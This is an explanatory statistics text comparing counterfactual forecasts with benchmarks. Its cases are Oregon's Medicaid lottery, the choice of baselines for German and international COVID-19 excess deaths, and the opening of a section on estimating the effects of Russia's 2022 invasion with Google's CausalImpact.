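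Supporters of expanding Medicaid often argued that insured people would see a doctor sooner and need fewer expensive emergency visits. But insurance also makes those visits cheaper for patients, so people might make more of them. Earlier studies without randomisation had mixed results. For example, emergency visits stayed level or fell after Massachusetts expanded insurance in 2006, but rose among young adults who gained cover.

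Taubman, Allen and colleagues (2014), in *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use*, used the lottery as a randomised trial. They counted emergency-department visits to 12 Portland-area hospitals by 24,646 people on the lottery list, of whom the state had drawn 9,626. In the 18 months or so after the first drawing, people who were not drawn averaged 1.02 visits. In Baicker and Svoronos's reanalysis, winning the lottery raised that average by 0.101 visits, with a standard error of 0.029.

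That is the effect of winning, but many winners never enrolled. Winning raised the share of people with Medicaid by only 24.7 percentage points. If winning changed emergency visits only through insurance, the effect on those who gained Medicaid by winning was 0.101/0.247, or about 0.41 visits, a rise of 40%. A later follow-up, listed on NBER's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* page, suggests that the higher use lasted at least two years. The forecast should be compared with 0.101, because the winners' series includes everyone the state drew.

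### A forecast with the wrong sign

Baicker, who had also worked on the trial, and Svoronos studied 9,612 of the lottery winners. They divided January 2007 to September 2009 into 72 two-week periods, 31 of them before the lottery began, and fitted a segmented regression.

Before the lottery, visits per person rose by 0.000241 each period. In the first period afterwards, the fitted line was 0.000828 visits below the extended earlier trend, and this gap widened by 0.000300 each period. Over the remaining 41 periods, the estimated effect is

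41 × (−0.000828) + (0 + 1 + … + 40) × (−0.000300) = −0.034 − 0.246 = −0.280

By this estimate, winning the lottery prevented more than a quarter of an emergency department visit per person. A state that relied on it would have concluded that insurance reduced such visits.

Baicker and Svoronos tried three corrections. They added the flu rate, in case a bad winter explained the earlier rise. They fitted a separate line to the sign-up period, from January 2008 to the first drawing. They also counted time from the date each of the eight groups of winners heard the result, instead of from March for everyone. The intervals in the table follow from their standard errors.

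| Method | Estimated effect (visits per person) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | +0.101 | +0.04 to +0.16 |
| Trend projection | −0.280 | −0.45 to −0.11 |
| With flu rate | −0.291 | −0.50 to −0.09 |
| With separate sign-up period | −0.069 | −0.23 to +0.09 |
| With each group's own date | −0.228 | −0.34 to −0.12 |
| Plain before-and-after comparison | +0.037 | +0.01 to +0.06 |

A curved trend moved the estimate even further from the trial's, and every version of the model gave an estimate with the wrong sign. All the versions relied on the same past rise, so their agreement was no evidence that the rise would have continued, even though analysts often find such agreement reassuring.

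The projection with a separate sign-up period differs from the trial by 0.169 visits with a standard error of 0.116, so chance could account for the gap. Baicker and Svoronos call all four projections a complete failure, which is too strong for this one. Under their own scheme, a comparison is "underpowered" when the gap is large enough to matter but not statistically significant, meaning the data are insufficient to tell whether the methods disagree.

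Here the trial makes it possible to separate the true effect from the forecast error. If the true effect was +0.101, the simple projection's error was −0.381, so the forecast was about 0.38 visits too high.

The regression coefficients show where most of that came from. The extended trend implies that winners would have made about 1.37 visits each without the lottery. People in the control group made 1.02. A flat line at the winners' earlier average, 0.0249 visits per period, would also have given 1.02 over 41 periods. The slope therefore accounts for nearly all of the error. (The trial estimate also adjusts for household size and earlier visits, so the figures do not match exactly.)

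A before-and-after comparison in effect uses that flat line as its forecast. Baicker and Svoronos report an effect of +0.037 for this comparison, although their coefficients imply a rise nearer +0.08 over the whole period. Both figures have the right sign. In Oregon, allowing for a trend made the estimate much worse than the before-and-after comparison it was supposed to improve on. The analysts had fitted a line to 14 months of data and extended it over the next 19, but 14 months is too short to tell a trend from a seasonal pattern.

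### A temporary rise mistaken for a trend

Visits were unusually high in the five periods just before the first drawing, when the waiting list was open. Baicker and Svoronos think hospitals were probably encouraging uninsured patients to sign up. People who had just been to an emergency department were then more likely to join the list, and many of them would have needed fewer visits later whether or not they won.

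Economists call the opposite pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described in 1978 how trainees' earnings fell shortly before they entered job training programmes. People tend to sign up after losing a job, and some would soon have found another without training. This is regression to the mean, as in Connecticut, except that here the exceptional figure determines who takes part rather than when the state acts.

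A trend makes the problem worse. Suppose a group normally makes 100 visits a month. Many of them sign up for insurance because they are ill, and in the five months before it starts the group makes 100, 100, 100, 110 and 120 visits. Without insurance, the group would return to 100 visits a month. Insurance adds 10, so the group makes 110 visits in each of the next five months.

The average over the five months before the start is 106. A straight line fitted to those months rises by 5 a month, and extending it gives forecasts of 121, 126, 131, 136 and 141.

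| Method | Average visits expected without insurance | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| True no-event path | 100 | +10 |
| Before-and-after comparison | 106 | +4 |
| Trend projection | 131 | −21 |

The pattern is close to Oregon's, with one estimate too small and the other large and negative. Both methods would have given +4 if the extra visits had been spread evenly, at 106 a month. The errors arise because the visits came at the end of the training window, where they tilt the line upward. For job training the signs are reversed, because falling earnings make the forecast too low and the programme looks better than it is.

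The trial avoids all this because the people in its control group signed up in the same way. Their visits also rose before the lottery and fell back afterwards, so subtracting one group's visits from the other's removes both changes.

Anticipation can produce a similar pattern in the data, as when smokers stock up before a cigarette tax. Those smokers change their behaviour because of the coming tax, whereas in Oregon people's recent visits affected whether they were in the data.

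An earlier forecast origin can deal with anticipation, but it may not remove selection, because the illnesses that lead people to sign up can begin at any time. In Oregon, fitting a separate line to the sign-up period roughly halved the slope for the earlier period, from 0.000241 to 0.000118, but visits were still rising during 2007. Baicker and Svoronos could not tell whether that rise was a general trend, a seasonal pattern or more of the same selection.

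### Tests for breaks before the event

Baicker and Svoronos suggest two checks that need only the series. In the first, a program that isn't given the event's date tests every plausible date for a change in the series and picks the one with the strongest evidence. If that date is far from the event, something else probably moved the series more than the event did. For the lottery winners, the program picked 31 December 2007, just before sign-up opened, with a p-value below 0.001.

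The other check measures how stable the series is. The analyst divides the series into short stretches and uses a Chow test at each boundary to look for a change. Baicker and Svoronos found 11 significant breaks before the lottery, one when it began and six afterwards. They concluded that the data fluctuated too much to support a credible forecast.

The count of eleven breaks in 31 periods probably overstates the number of separate disturbances, since one lasting shift can produce significant results at several neighbouring boundaries. The first check is more informative because it showed that the largest change in the series happened before anyone had won the lottery. An analyst without the trial could have seen this and distrusted the projection.

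Passing a break test would be weaker evidence, because these tests suit abrupt changes and may miss the gradual effect of a waiting list that slowly fills with people in worsening health. Baicker and Svoronos also treat finding no break at all as evidence that a programme had no effect, but in a noisy series it may only mean that the effect was modest.

They then analysed yearly emergency visits for all of Oregon, using 2008 as the date of the event. With data for 2001 to 2010, the regression showed a jump of 22 visits per 1,000 people, followed by a decline of about 18 a year relative to the earlier trend. Both were highly significant. When they added data for 2011 to 2013, the jump shrank to 9, the change in slope nearly vanished, and neither was clearly different from zero.

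The forecast was the same in both versions because it depended only on the years before 2008. The straight line for the later years changed, since it was at first fitted to only three points. We can learn little about the lottery from these figures, because it reached only a small fraction of Oregon's population, but they show how an analyst could have reported a striking effect in 2011 and no longer found it by 2014.

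### Nine comparisons that mostly agreed

The best evidence for such forecasts comes from trials in health care, beginning with a Norwegian trial of a programme that encouraged family doctors to prescribe a recommended drug for high blood pressure. Fretheim (2025) recalls in *Evaluating health system interventions* that the trial's results were less useful by the time they appeared because it had taken so long, and that the researchers wondered whether a quicker method would have given the same answer. A segmented regression using only the doctors who received the programme estimated an effect of 12%, compared with 9% in the trial.

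Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, extended this to nine comparisons from eight cluster trials, including the Norwegian one. Cluster trials randomise whole clinics or hospitals instead of individual patients. The researchers tried not to learn the published results until they had finished their own analysis, and measured each effect as the gap between the two fitted lines halfway through the later period. In eight of the nine comparisons, the 95% intervals from the two methods overlapped.

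The exception was a British trial that added short educational messages to diabetes test results sent to family doctors. The share of tests showing good blood sugar control had been falling, but the decline stopped when the messages began. Comparing these practices' results with a forecast from their own past would have made the messages look effective. But the decline also stopped at the same time in practices that did not receive the messages, and Fretheim and colleagues never found out why. Subtracting the control practices' figures brought the estimate into line with the trial's result.

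The researchers started with 524 potentially relevant trials and ended with usable data from eight, so the nine comparisons are not a random sample. Only four of the trials had at least six time points before and after the programme, which they regard as the minimum for a reliable result. The shorter series produced such wide intervals that overlap was almost guaranteed.

### Why the verdicts differ

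Part of the disagreement comes from the standard used to judge success. Overlapping intervals are easy to achieve. A trial of chest pain units in British hospitals estimated that the units raised the share of patients admitted by 1.5 percentage points (interval −2.7 to +5.8). The forecast based on the treated hospitals' own past gave a fall of 5.2 points (interval −9.0 to −1.3). Fretheim and colleagues counted this as agreement because both intervals include values around −2.

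The two estimates are 6.7 points apart. If their errors were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 2.9 points and its 95% interval would run from about 1 to 12 points, so the estimates would differ significantly even though their own intervals overlap. If overlapping intervals counted as agreement, Oregon's projection with a separate sign-up period would also agree with the trial, despite having the opposite sign.

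In the chest pain trial, the error may not have been in the forecast. Before the units opened, admissions had been rising slightly in the treated hospitals and falling slightly in the others, a difference that can happen by chance when a limited number of hospitals are randomised. The standard trial analysis did not account for those trends. When Fretheim and colleagues allowed for them in both groups, they estimated a fall of 8.1 points.

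*Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons* (Steiner and Wong, 2018) recommends combining two tests. A significance test checks whether the gap between the estimates is clearly different from zero, and an equivalence test checks whether it is clearly smaller than some tolerable amount. A noisy comparison can fail to show either, and then it supports neither method.

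The standard does not explain everything, because the simple Oregon projection fails even the overlap test. Selection is the more important difference. In the health care trials, the series covered the patients or staff of whole clinics, so a recent rise in people's own figures was not the reason they were included. Oregon's lottery winners had signed up themselves, some of them soon after an emergency visit. Baicker and Svoronos advise against using a single series for any programme that selects participants on the outcome it is meant to change.

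Spreading the start over several dates doesn't fix this. Thompson, Yeaton and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the Reach of the Common Cause Design Using Meta-Analytic Methods*, removed the control groups from randomised studies of a pain treatment and of exam tutoring, then pooled the before-and-after changes. The pooled changes generally matched the full studies in direction and statistical significance. They argue that when many groups start at different times, the disturbances affecting each group may cancel out. Oregon notified its lottery winners in eight batches, but all of them came from the same waiting list, so the forecasts for the batches erred in the same direction.

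Baicker and Svoronos also suggest that the method may suit local programmes better than policies covering a whole population, because an analyst studying one hospital is more likely to know what else changed there. This is plausible, but their evidence does not test it. Oregon's projection seems to have failed because of who signed up, and a national law has no sign-up period. The diabetes trial was local, and an unexplained change still made the forecast wrong.

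### What control groups add

Most later comparisons are more encouraging, but they test a different design, in which the analyst supplements the treated group's past with a non-randomised comparison group. Anglin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *The validity of causal claims with repeated measures designs*, studied a Medicaid experiment in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey that let patients direct their own care. Across several comparison groups and two outcomes, the average gap between this design's estimates of medical spending and the trial's was below 0.01 standard deviations. The estimates were closer to the trial's when the comparison group's earlier trend ran parallel to the treated group's.

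Even with a comparison group, models that projected each group's earlier trend were slightly more biased and less precise than models that used only its earlier average. The difference was small, unlike in Oregon, presumably because a comparison group limits how much a mistaken trend can distort the estimate.

*Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* reviewed 12 such comparisons and found an average bias between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. All but one of the studies came within 0.10 standard deviations of their benchmark. Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021) equate 0.10 with moving a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile. Their paper, *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, combined 39 within-study comparisons and found the least bias in studies that had an earlier measure of the outcome,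 a comparison group from the same area and a fairly rich set of background variables. An earlier measure alone, which is all a single series offers, allowed larger errors.

Sims, Anders and Zieger (2022), in *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, took four English school programmes and compared the design's estimates with the results of the programmes' trials. The average difference was 0.03 school-level standard deviations, but the trials were very imprecise. Giving more weight to the more precise comparisons raised the average to 0.11, with a standard error of up to 0.10, so the true bias could be close to zero or as large as many of the effects that such studies look for.

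The detailed results from Sims and colleagues fit what happened in Oregon. Their estimates were closest to the trial results for the two programmes with parallel earlier trends, and further away for the two with curved, diverging trends. They forecast only one year ahead, but cite other research in which longer projections were more biased.

They also point out that these comparisons include only programmes that somebody could randomise. A good record among clinics and schools is therefore only indirect evidence that a forecast based on past data will be right for wars, pandemics and national laws.

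## Deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic: what counts as normal

Researchers estimated the death toll of the COVID-19 pandemic by using data from pre-pandemic years to forecast how many people would have died without it. They subtracted this forecast from the number of deaths from all causes to get excess deaths. For Germany in 2020 and 2021, published estimates range from 11,500 fewer deaths than normal to 203,000 more. Nobody seriously disputes that about two million people died in those years, but researchers disagree about how many deaths would have been normal.

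### One country, three baselines

Epidemiologists call the counterfactual forecast "expected deaths", or the baseline. Counting deaths from all causes avoids relying on COVID-19 tests and death certificates, which vary between countries, but it requires good death registration. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, 2022) describes how the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated excess deaths for 194 countries. The WHO had no death figures from the pandemic years for 84 of them, so it had to estimate the observed deaths as well as the expected ones. For Indonesia, scaling up the deaths recorded in Jakarta gave about 1,024,000 excess deaths, while a model based on other countries' data gave 495,000.

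Germany registers deaths reliably, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the baseline. The table compares three simple choices.

| Baseline | Training window | Excess deaths, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier years | 2016–2019 | 148,000 |
| Straight line | 2012–2019 | 84,000 |
| Flexible curve | 2015–2019 | 195,000 |

The totals for the average and the line start in March 2020 and come from Ragnitz (2024), *Unsicherheiten bei der Ermittlung von Übersterblichkeit während der Corona-Pandemie*. Many analysts average five years, but Ragnitz averaged four, following Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The estimate from the flexible curve is the one the WHO published in May 2022.

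### The WHO's curve

The WHO's model added a seasonal pattern to a yearly trend, both on a logarithmic scale. It fitted the yearly trend with a spline, a smooth curve that bends to follow the data. Germany's last two years before the pandemic were unusual, with a severe flu season in 2018 and relatively few deaths in 2019. The WHO had also scaled up the counts for 2016 to 2018 to allow for unregistered deaths, which made 2019 look lower still. The curve followed this drop and carried it forward into 2020 and 2021, so the baseline was too low and the estimate of excess deaths too high.

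Jon Wakefield, the statistician who led the modelling, said his team saw the problem "almost straight away", according to UW Biostatistics. The team removed the scaling and replaced the spline with a straight trend, which cut the estimate by 37%, from 195,000 to 122,000. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, the journal version, gives the new figure. A similar correction raised Sweden's estimate from 11,300 to 13,400.

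The 95% interval was 161,000 to 229,000 for the first German estimate and 101,000 to 143,000 for the second, so the two do not overlap. Both intervals cover only uncertainty about the fitted average, not the choice of model or the ordinary variation in deaths from year to year.

Researchers disagree about which mistake caused the problem. Knutson and colleagues report that the spline and the straight line gave similar estimates once they removed the scaling. But when Ferenci (2023) fitted a spline to unscaled German data in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*, the spline still turned downwards. Ferenci used weekly data and counted 53 weeks in 2015. The extra week raised the first year's total and may have made the series look more curved.

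Ferenci also generated artificial death series modelled on Germany's, with random flu seasons and heatwaves, and used the years to 2019 to forecast 2020 to 2023. Because the no-event path of an artificial series is known, Ferenci could measure each forecast's error directly. In the series most like Germany's, the average had a mean squared error about 2.5 times that of the straight line, even with the best starting year for each. The line did well only if the trend was steady over its training window. Splines also worked if their flexibility was kept low. They did best at a setting of 3, whereas the software's default, which the WHO probably used, is 10. But when the artificial deaths had no trend, or rose and then fell, the plain average had the smallest error.

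Experts still disagreed after the revision. Science Media Center's *Global excess mortality due to COVID-19* (2022) quotes Christoph Rothe, a statistician at the University of Mannheim, who thought the revised figure of 122,000 was still well above more reliable estimates of about 70,000 and 35,000. Jonas Schöley, a demographer who had criticised the first German figure, considered the corrected model reliable for countries with good records. *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration* gives a much lower estimate, putting Germany's total at 11,500 below normal, and concludes that people were "dying as usual".

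### How a baseline tilts

One or two unusual years can distort each method's forecast, as an invented country shows. Suppose its population is ageing, so deaths would normally rise by 10,000 a year, from 900,000 in 2015 to 940,000 in 2019 and 980,000 in 2023. A severe flu season adds 20,000 deaths in 2018, and a mild one removes 20,000 in 2019. Recorded deaths for 2015 to 2019 are then 900,000, 910,000, 920,000, 950,000 and 920,000.

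No pandemic follows, and deaths return to their normal path. The true excess is zero every year, but the three baselines give these results, in thousands:

| Baseline | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year average | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 180 |
| Straight line | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 36 |
| Curve | 32 | 51 | 70 | 89 | 242 |

The average stays at 920 while normal deaths keep rising, so it falls another 10 behind each year. The straight line rises by 8 a year instead of 10. The severe season raises its slope by 2, but the mild season lowers it by 4, because the last year in the window has twice as much influence on the slope as the year before. The curve is a parabola fitted to the five years and then extended at its final slope. It bends downward to fit the drop from 950 to 920, so the extension falls by about 9 a year.

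The forecast can also be too high. If the only unusual year had been a severe flu season in 2019, the straight line would have been too steep. Its forecast would have been 16 too high in 2020 and 28 too high in 2023, enough to hide a moderate epidemic.

De Nicola and Kauermann (2023) note in *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* that the number of Germans aged 80 and over grew by about 25% between 2015 and 2020. Ageing alone adds about 2%, or nearly 20,000, to Germany's expected deaths each year. A straight-line trend can account for steady ageing, but Germany's population ages unevenly because the Second World War left some generations much larger than others.

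De Nicola and Kauermann therefore calculate expected deaths from the age of the population:

expected deaths = sum over ages x of (probability of dying at age x) × (number of people aged x)

The calculation combines the probability of death at each age in 2015 to 2019 with the number of people of that age at the start of each pandemic year. Someone who dies at 80 may have been 79 on 1 January, so it averages the probabilities for neighbouring ages. This gives 2,005,161 expected deaths for 2020 and 2021 together. Germany recorded 2,009,259, so the excess is only 4,098.

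This method probably sets the baseline too high, because it holds death rates at each age at their 2015–2019 level when they have been falling for decades. De Nicola and Kauermann reply that a trend estimated from a few years is unstable and need not continue. The choice of years matters here too. When they used only 2017 to 2019, when death rates were slightly lower, the excess rose from 4,098 to 23,775 deaths. Their preliminary estimate of the excess for 2021 alone was 2.3% in *An update on excess mortality in the second year* (2022), compared with 1.2% in the later paper.

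In a country where people are living longer and the population is ageing, adding earlier years to the baseline raises the estimate of excess deaths if the analyst averages death counts, because fewer people died in those years. It lowers the estimate if the analyst averages death rates at each age, because those rates used to be higher.

### How the gap widens by 2023

Ragnitz applied five baselines to the same German figures:

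| Baseline | 2020 (from March) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths, 2016–2019 | 57,758 | 90,235 | 132,818 | 90,961 |
| Median deaths, previous four years | 63,565 | 88,144 | 110,564 | 28,720 |
| Straight line through deaths, 2012–2019 | 35,890 | 48,385 | 79,104 | 25,484 |
| Death rates by age, with trend from 2012–2019 | 27,414 | 48,469 | 86,393 | 20,893 |
| Death rates by age, fixed at 2016–2019 level | 10,403 | 20,600 | 51,077 | −23,665 |

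The difference between the average and the straight line grows from about 22,000 deaths in 2020 to 65,000 in 2023. The difference between fixed and falling death rates grows from 17,000 in 2020 to 45,000 in 2023. Over the whole period, the average gives about 372,000 excess deaths and fixed death rates give 58,000.

The forecasts from the straight line and from falling death rates differ by no more than 9,000 deaths in any year. The straight line combines the rise in deaths from ageing with the fall from longer lives, whereas the other method estimates the two separately. Their agreement is some reassurance that the line's allowance for ageing is not far off. But both methods extend the trends of 2012 to 2019, so they could be wrong together, as the Oregon projections were.

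### Sixty-six training windows

In *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023) tested the choice of years by estimating excess deaths in 33 countries from every run of consecutive years between 2009 and 2019. The runs ranged from one year to eleven, giving 66 training windows. They adjusted for age but assumed no trend.

For Germany in 2020 and 2021, the estimates range from 4.3% below normal to 4.6% above, or from about 90,000 fewer deaths than normal to nearly 90,000 more. For the United States, they range from 14.4% to 18.7% above normal. American death rates had barely changed in the decade before the pandemic, so the estimates depended little on which years the researchers used to forecast normal deaths.

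The German range overstates the reasonable disagreement because it includes a baseline made from 2009 alone, which Levitt and colleagues accept is not very appropriate for 2021. Death rates fell in all 33 countries between 2009 and 2019, so baseline windows that include older years give lower estimates of excess deaths. Germany's average excess is 1.1% when all windows count equally, and 3.1%, or about 60,000 deaths, under the weighting that most favours recent years.

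Levitt and colleagues also found that countries kept roughly the same order whichever window they used. The United States had the highest excess in 50 of the 66 analyses, and South Korea the lowest in 59. But in *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022) found that the rankings of 26 countries changed when they varied the measure of mortality, the method and the time unit as well as the training window. The measure and the method made the largest difference. A likely reason is that changing the window shifts most countries' estimates in the same direction, whereas a method that ignores ageing inflates the excess only where the population is ageing quickly.

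The main international estimates show the same pattern. De Nicola and Kauermann collected six of them for 2020 and 2021, including figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute, and from the World Mortality Dataset, which supplies Our World in Data. An earlier calculation by Levitt's team adjusts for age in five broad groups.

| Estimate | Baseline | Germany | South Korea | United States |
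|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHME | Weighted mix of six models | 203,000 | 4,630 | 1,130,000 |
| WHO, revised | Spline, or a line for Germany | 122,432 | 6,288 | 932,458 |
| *The Economist* | Straight line | 113,242 | 6,967 | 1,017,655 |
| World Mortality Dataset | Straight line | 88,446 | 7,529 | 961,032 |
| Levitt's team | Death rates, five age groups | 54,740 | −30,286 | 871,295 |
| De Nicola and Kauermann | Death rates, single years of age | 4,098 | −62,034 | 920,731 |

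For the United States, the highest estimate of excess deaths is 1.3 times the lowest. For Germany, it is about 50 times the lowest. For South Korea, whose population is ageing fast, the estimate is positive or negative depending on whether the method adjusts for age. As with the British seat belt law, a large effect appears with almost any choice of model.

Smaller choices also affect the estimates. *The Economist* and the World Mortality Dataset fit the same kind of line, yet their totals for Germany differ by 25,000 deaths. Knutson and colleagues mention that the World Mortality Dataset removes deaths due to heatwaves, which could contribute to such gaps.

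### A bundle of causes

Even a perfect baseline would not give the number of people the virus killed. Following the account by Knutson and colleagues, the true effect is a sum:

excess deaths = deaths from infection + other deaths the crisis caused − deaths the crisis prevented

The crisis caused other deaths when hospitals were overwhelmed or people put off treatment. It also prevented deaths from flu, traffic accidents and air pollution, because people stayed at home and had less contact with each other. Knutson and colleagues did not try to separate these effects because they believed the necessary data did not exist.

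De Nicola and Kauermann estimate that about 5,200 fewer people died in New Zealand in 2020 and 2021 than expected, while the official count of COVID-19 deaths was 51. Germany officially recorded 117,692 COVID-19 deaths, far more than the 4,098 excess deaths they estimate there. They warn against taking such a gap as proof of over-reporting, since fewer deaths from other causes can offset deaths from the virus. Part of the German gap may come from the baseline. If the baseline assumes falling death rates, as Ragnitz's does, the excess is about 76,000 and the gap shrinks from 114,000 to 42,000.

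Excess deaths can't show whether lockdowns saved lives, because they are measured against a forecast of deaths with neither the virus nor the restrictions. Judging the restrictions would require a forecast of deaths with the virus but without the restrictions, and data from before 2020 include no such period.

The baseline also depends on whether a normal year includes flu. *A comprehensive analysis of all-cause and cause-specific excess deaths in 30 countries* cites an earlier estimate of 25,900 excess deaths in Germany for 2020. The baseline for that estimate left out the weeks of 2016 to 2019 affected by flu outbreaks or heatwaves. Removing those weeks lowers the baseline, so flu deaths prevented during the pandemic do little to reduce the estimate. De Nicola and Kauermann included flu seasons and found 8,291 fewer deaths than expected that year, though their method also differs in other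 ways.

The total can also include deaths from other events. Peru has the highest excess death rate in the WHO's estimates, but Hanno Ulmer, a medical statistician quoted by Science Media Center, points out that the country apparently also had strong dengue outbreaks in those years.

### Deaths brought forward

Some people who died in 2020 would have died soon anyway, so a total of excess deaths means little without an end date. Suppose a pandemic kills 100 people in one year. Without it, 40 of them would have died in the second year, 20 in the third, 10 in the fourth and 30 later. If the pandemic has no other effect on deaths, they are 100 higher in the first year, then 40, 20 and 10 lower in the next three. The cumulative excess is 100 after one year and 30 after four, and it eventually reaches zero because all 100 people would have died at some point.

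De Nicola and Kauermann estimate that Belgium had 10,706 excess deaths in 2020 and 4,236 fewer deaths than expected in 2021, even though it recorded 8,679 COVID-19 deaths that year. Some people who died in 2020 may otherwise have died in 2021, but a winter with little flu would also produce this pattern.

Levitt and colleagues looked for such deaths by averaging over longer periods, and found that the excess shrank. Slovakia's fell from 19.9% in 2021 to 1.7% for 2018 to 2021. This is weak evidence because the longer periods add years from before the pandemic, and a proper test needs the years that followed. Including two ordinary years in the average roughly halves a two-year excess, however long the victims would otherwise have lived.

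Age-based baselines only partly account for these deaths. The forecast for 2021 uses the population at the start of that year, which no longer includes those who died in 2020, so the pandemic has altered the forecast itself. In the example, if people of the victims' age normally have a 10% chance of dying each year, removing 100 of them lowers the second year's baseline by 10, and the estimated effect is −30 instead of −40. In the United States, expected deaths had been rising steadily but grew by only 0.3% from 2020 to 2021, which De Nicola and Kauermann attribute to the number of old people who had died.

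### How long a 2019 baseline lasts

Excess deaths in Germany were highest in 2022 under all five of Ragnitz's baselines. If the pandemic had mainly brought deaths forward, the later years should have shown a deficit. According to Schöley, COVID-19 was no longer the main cause of the excess by autumn 2022, and other infections were probably playing a larger part. An excess measured against 2019 was by then a poor guide to the effect of the virus.

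More than a million people, mainly refugees from Ukraine, also joined Germany's population in 2022. They would presumably have come without the pandemic too, so a forecast of deaths without it should include them, but a baseline built from death counts up to 2019 does not. Most were young, so they had little effect on expected deaths.

Ragnitz found the same waves of excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 with every method, but the size of the excess was much less certain. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates grew from 53,000 in 2020 to 115,000 in 2023, when it was unclear even whether deaths were above or below the expected number. Researchers could therefore still use a 2019 baseline to date a German wave in 2022, but not to produce a useful total for 2023.

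A large effect can remain clear even when estimates of the baseline differ considerably, so there is no fixed date after which a baseline stops being useful. For periods well beyond 2021, De Nicola and Kauermann recommend allowing for expected changes in life expectancy, which their method leaves out.

### Training on years that include the pandemic

Analysts measuring the effect of a new event, such as a heatwave, now have the pandemic in their recent training data. If they neither exclude nor adjust for that period, it can distort the new baseline.

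Germany's Federal Statistical Office uses the median of the previous four years, so its baseline for 2023 came from 2019 to 2022. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two. For the last weeks of 2023, these were the figures for 2020 and 2021, both raised by winter waves of COVID-19. The method therefore showed far fewer deaths than expected in those weeks, while the other four methods showed an excess. Its total for the whole year is close to the straight line's, but probably by luck, since it also ignores ageing, which makes the baseline too low.

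A model can fit the data well and still give a misleading baseline. *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches* compares models for Italy and reports a typical error of 654 for one and 805 for another. The first model's error was smaller largely because its baseline included deaths from 2020 and 2021, so the model was partly fitted to the pandemic whose effect it was supposed to measure.

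Researchers can omit the pandemic years or mark them with a dummy variable, as they would for any earlier shock. *Mortality trends and socioeconomic inequalities in sickle cell disease in Colombia, 2012–2023* uses both remedies. A model with a term for the pandemic estimated an immediate change in deaths of −19% (interval −41% to +11%). A forecast from the earlier trend gave 169 expected deaths for 2020 and 2021, against 136 observed, a change of −20% (interval −32% to −5%). When the researchers left out those two years, deaths still rose over the whole period.

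An analyst who omits 2020 and 2021, or uses a dummy variable that ends in 2021, assumes that the series returned to its old pattern in 2022. It may not have done so in Colombia, where the trend was lower after the pandemic than before it. A single line fitted to both periods would then have a slope that fits neither.

The remaining option is to correct the affected figures. *Back to normal* (Moriña, Fernández-Fontelo and Guillén, 2026) proposes a method for health insurers, whose records of medical care use also cover the pandemic. The method tests whether a shock changed the figures and corrects for it before the insurer fits its own model. Such corrections often use an offset, a fixed term that scales the expected count. If a clinic had 600 visits in a month when 1,000 were expected, an offset of log(0.6) lets the model treat that month as an ordinary one at 60% of its usual level.

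The 1,000 is itself a counterfactual forecast. If the clinic would really have had 900 visits, the corrected figure is 11% too high, and a new baseline trained on it will contain part of that error. The new baseline's prediction interval will also be too narrow if the analyst treats the corrected months as observed data.

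## Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022: no-war scenarios when everyone is affected

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. *Financial market reactions to the Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Neely, 2022) reports that between 21 February and 8 March oil rose by about 35% and wheat by about 45%, while share prices fell by more than 10%. The war affected almost every economy, so economists have few unaffected countries to compare with, whereas analysts of California's tobacco programme could compare the state with others that had none. Economists have still published many estimates of what 2022 would have looked like without the war, based on very different assumptions.

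### A forecast that leans on other series

CausalImpact is a free program from Google that combines a series' own past with control series. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, built it on a state-space model, which has two kinds of equation. One kind describes hidden quantities that drift over time, and the other describes how they produce the observed figures. A common version is

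y(t) = μ(t) + β·x(t) + ε(t)

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + δ(t) + η(t)

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + ζ(t)

Here μ(t) is the underlying level, δ(t) is its slope, x(t) holds the control series, β holds their coefficients, and ε, η and ζ are random shocks. The model is close to Harvey and Durbin's seat belt model but has no event dummy. The program fits the model to the training window and then forecasts.

An analyst may have dozens of candidate controls and no good reason to prefer some over others. The program gives each control's coefficient a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which it is either exactly zero (the spike) or drawn from a wide bell curve (the slab). If the analyst expects three of ten candidates to matter, each starts with a 30% chance of a non-zero coefficient. Controls that closely tracked the series before the event end up with a higher chance, and the forecast averages over many combinations of controls.

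To simulate one no-event path, the program draws a set of coefficients and a final pre-event level that fit the training window. It then runs the level forward with new random shocks and adds β·x(t), using the controls' actual post-event values. Subtracting this path from the observed series gives one possible history of the effect. The spread of many such histories gives an interval for each date and for the cumulative effect, as in Miratrix's bail reform simulations.

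Brodersen and colleagues tested CausalImpact on an advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 American market areas, chosen at random. The experiment showed 84,700 extra clicks through to the advertiser's website. CausalImpact estimated 88,400 with the other areas as controls. With web searches related to the advertiser's industry as controls instead, it estimated 85,900, an increase of 21% (interval 12% to 30%).

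Industry searches worked as a control because one advertiser is unlikely to change how often people search for a whole industry's products. It is much harder to find a useful control series that a major war doesn't affect.

### The Moscow stock market

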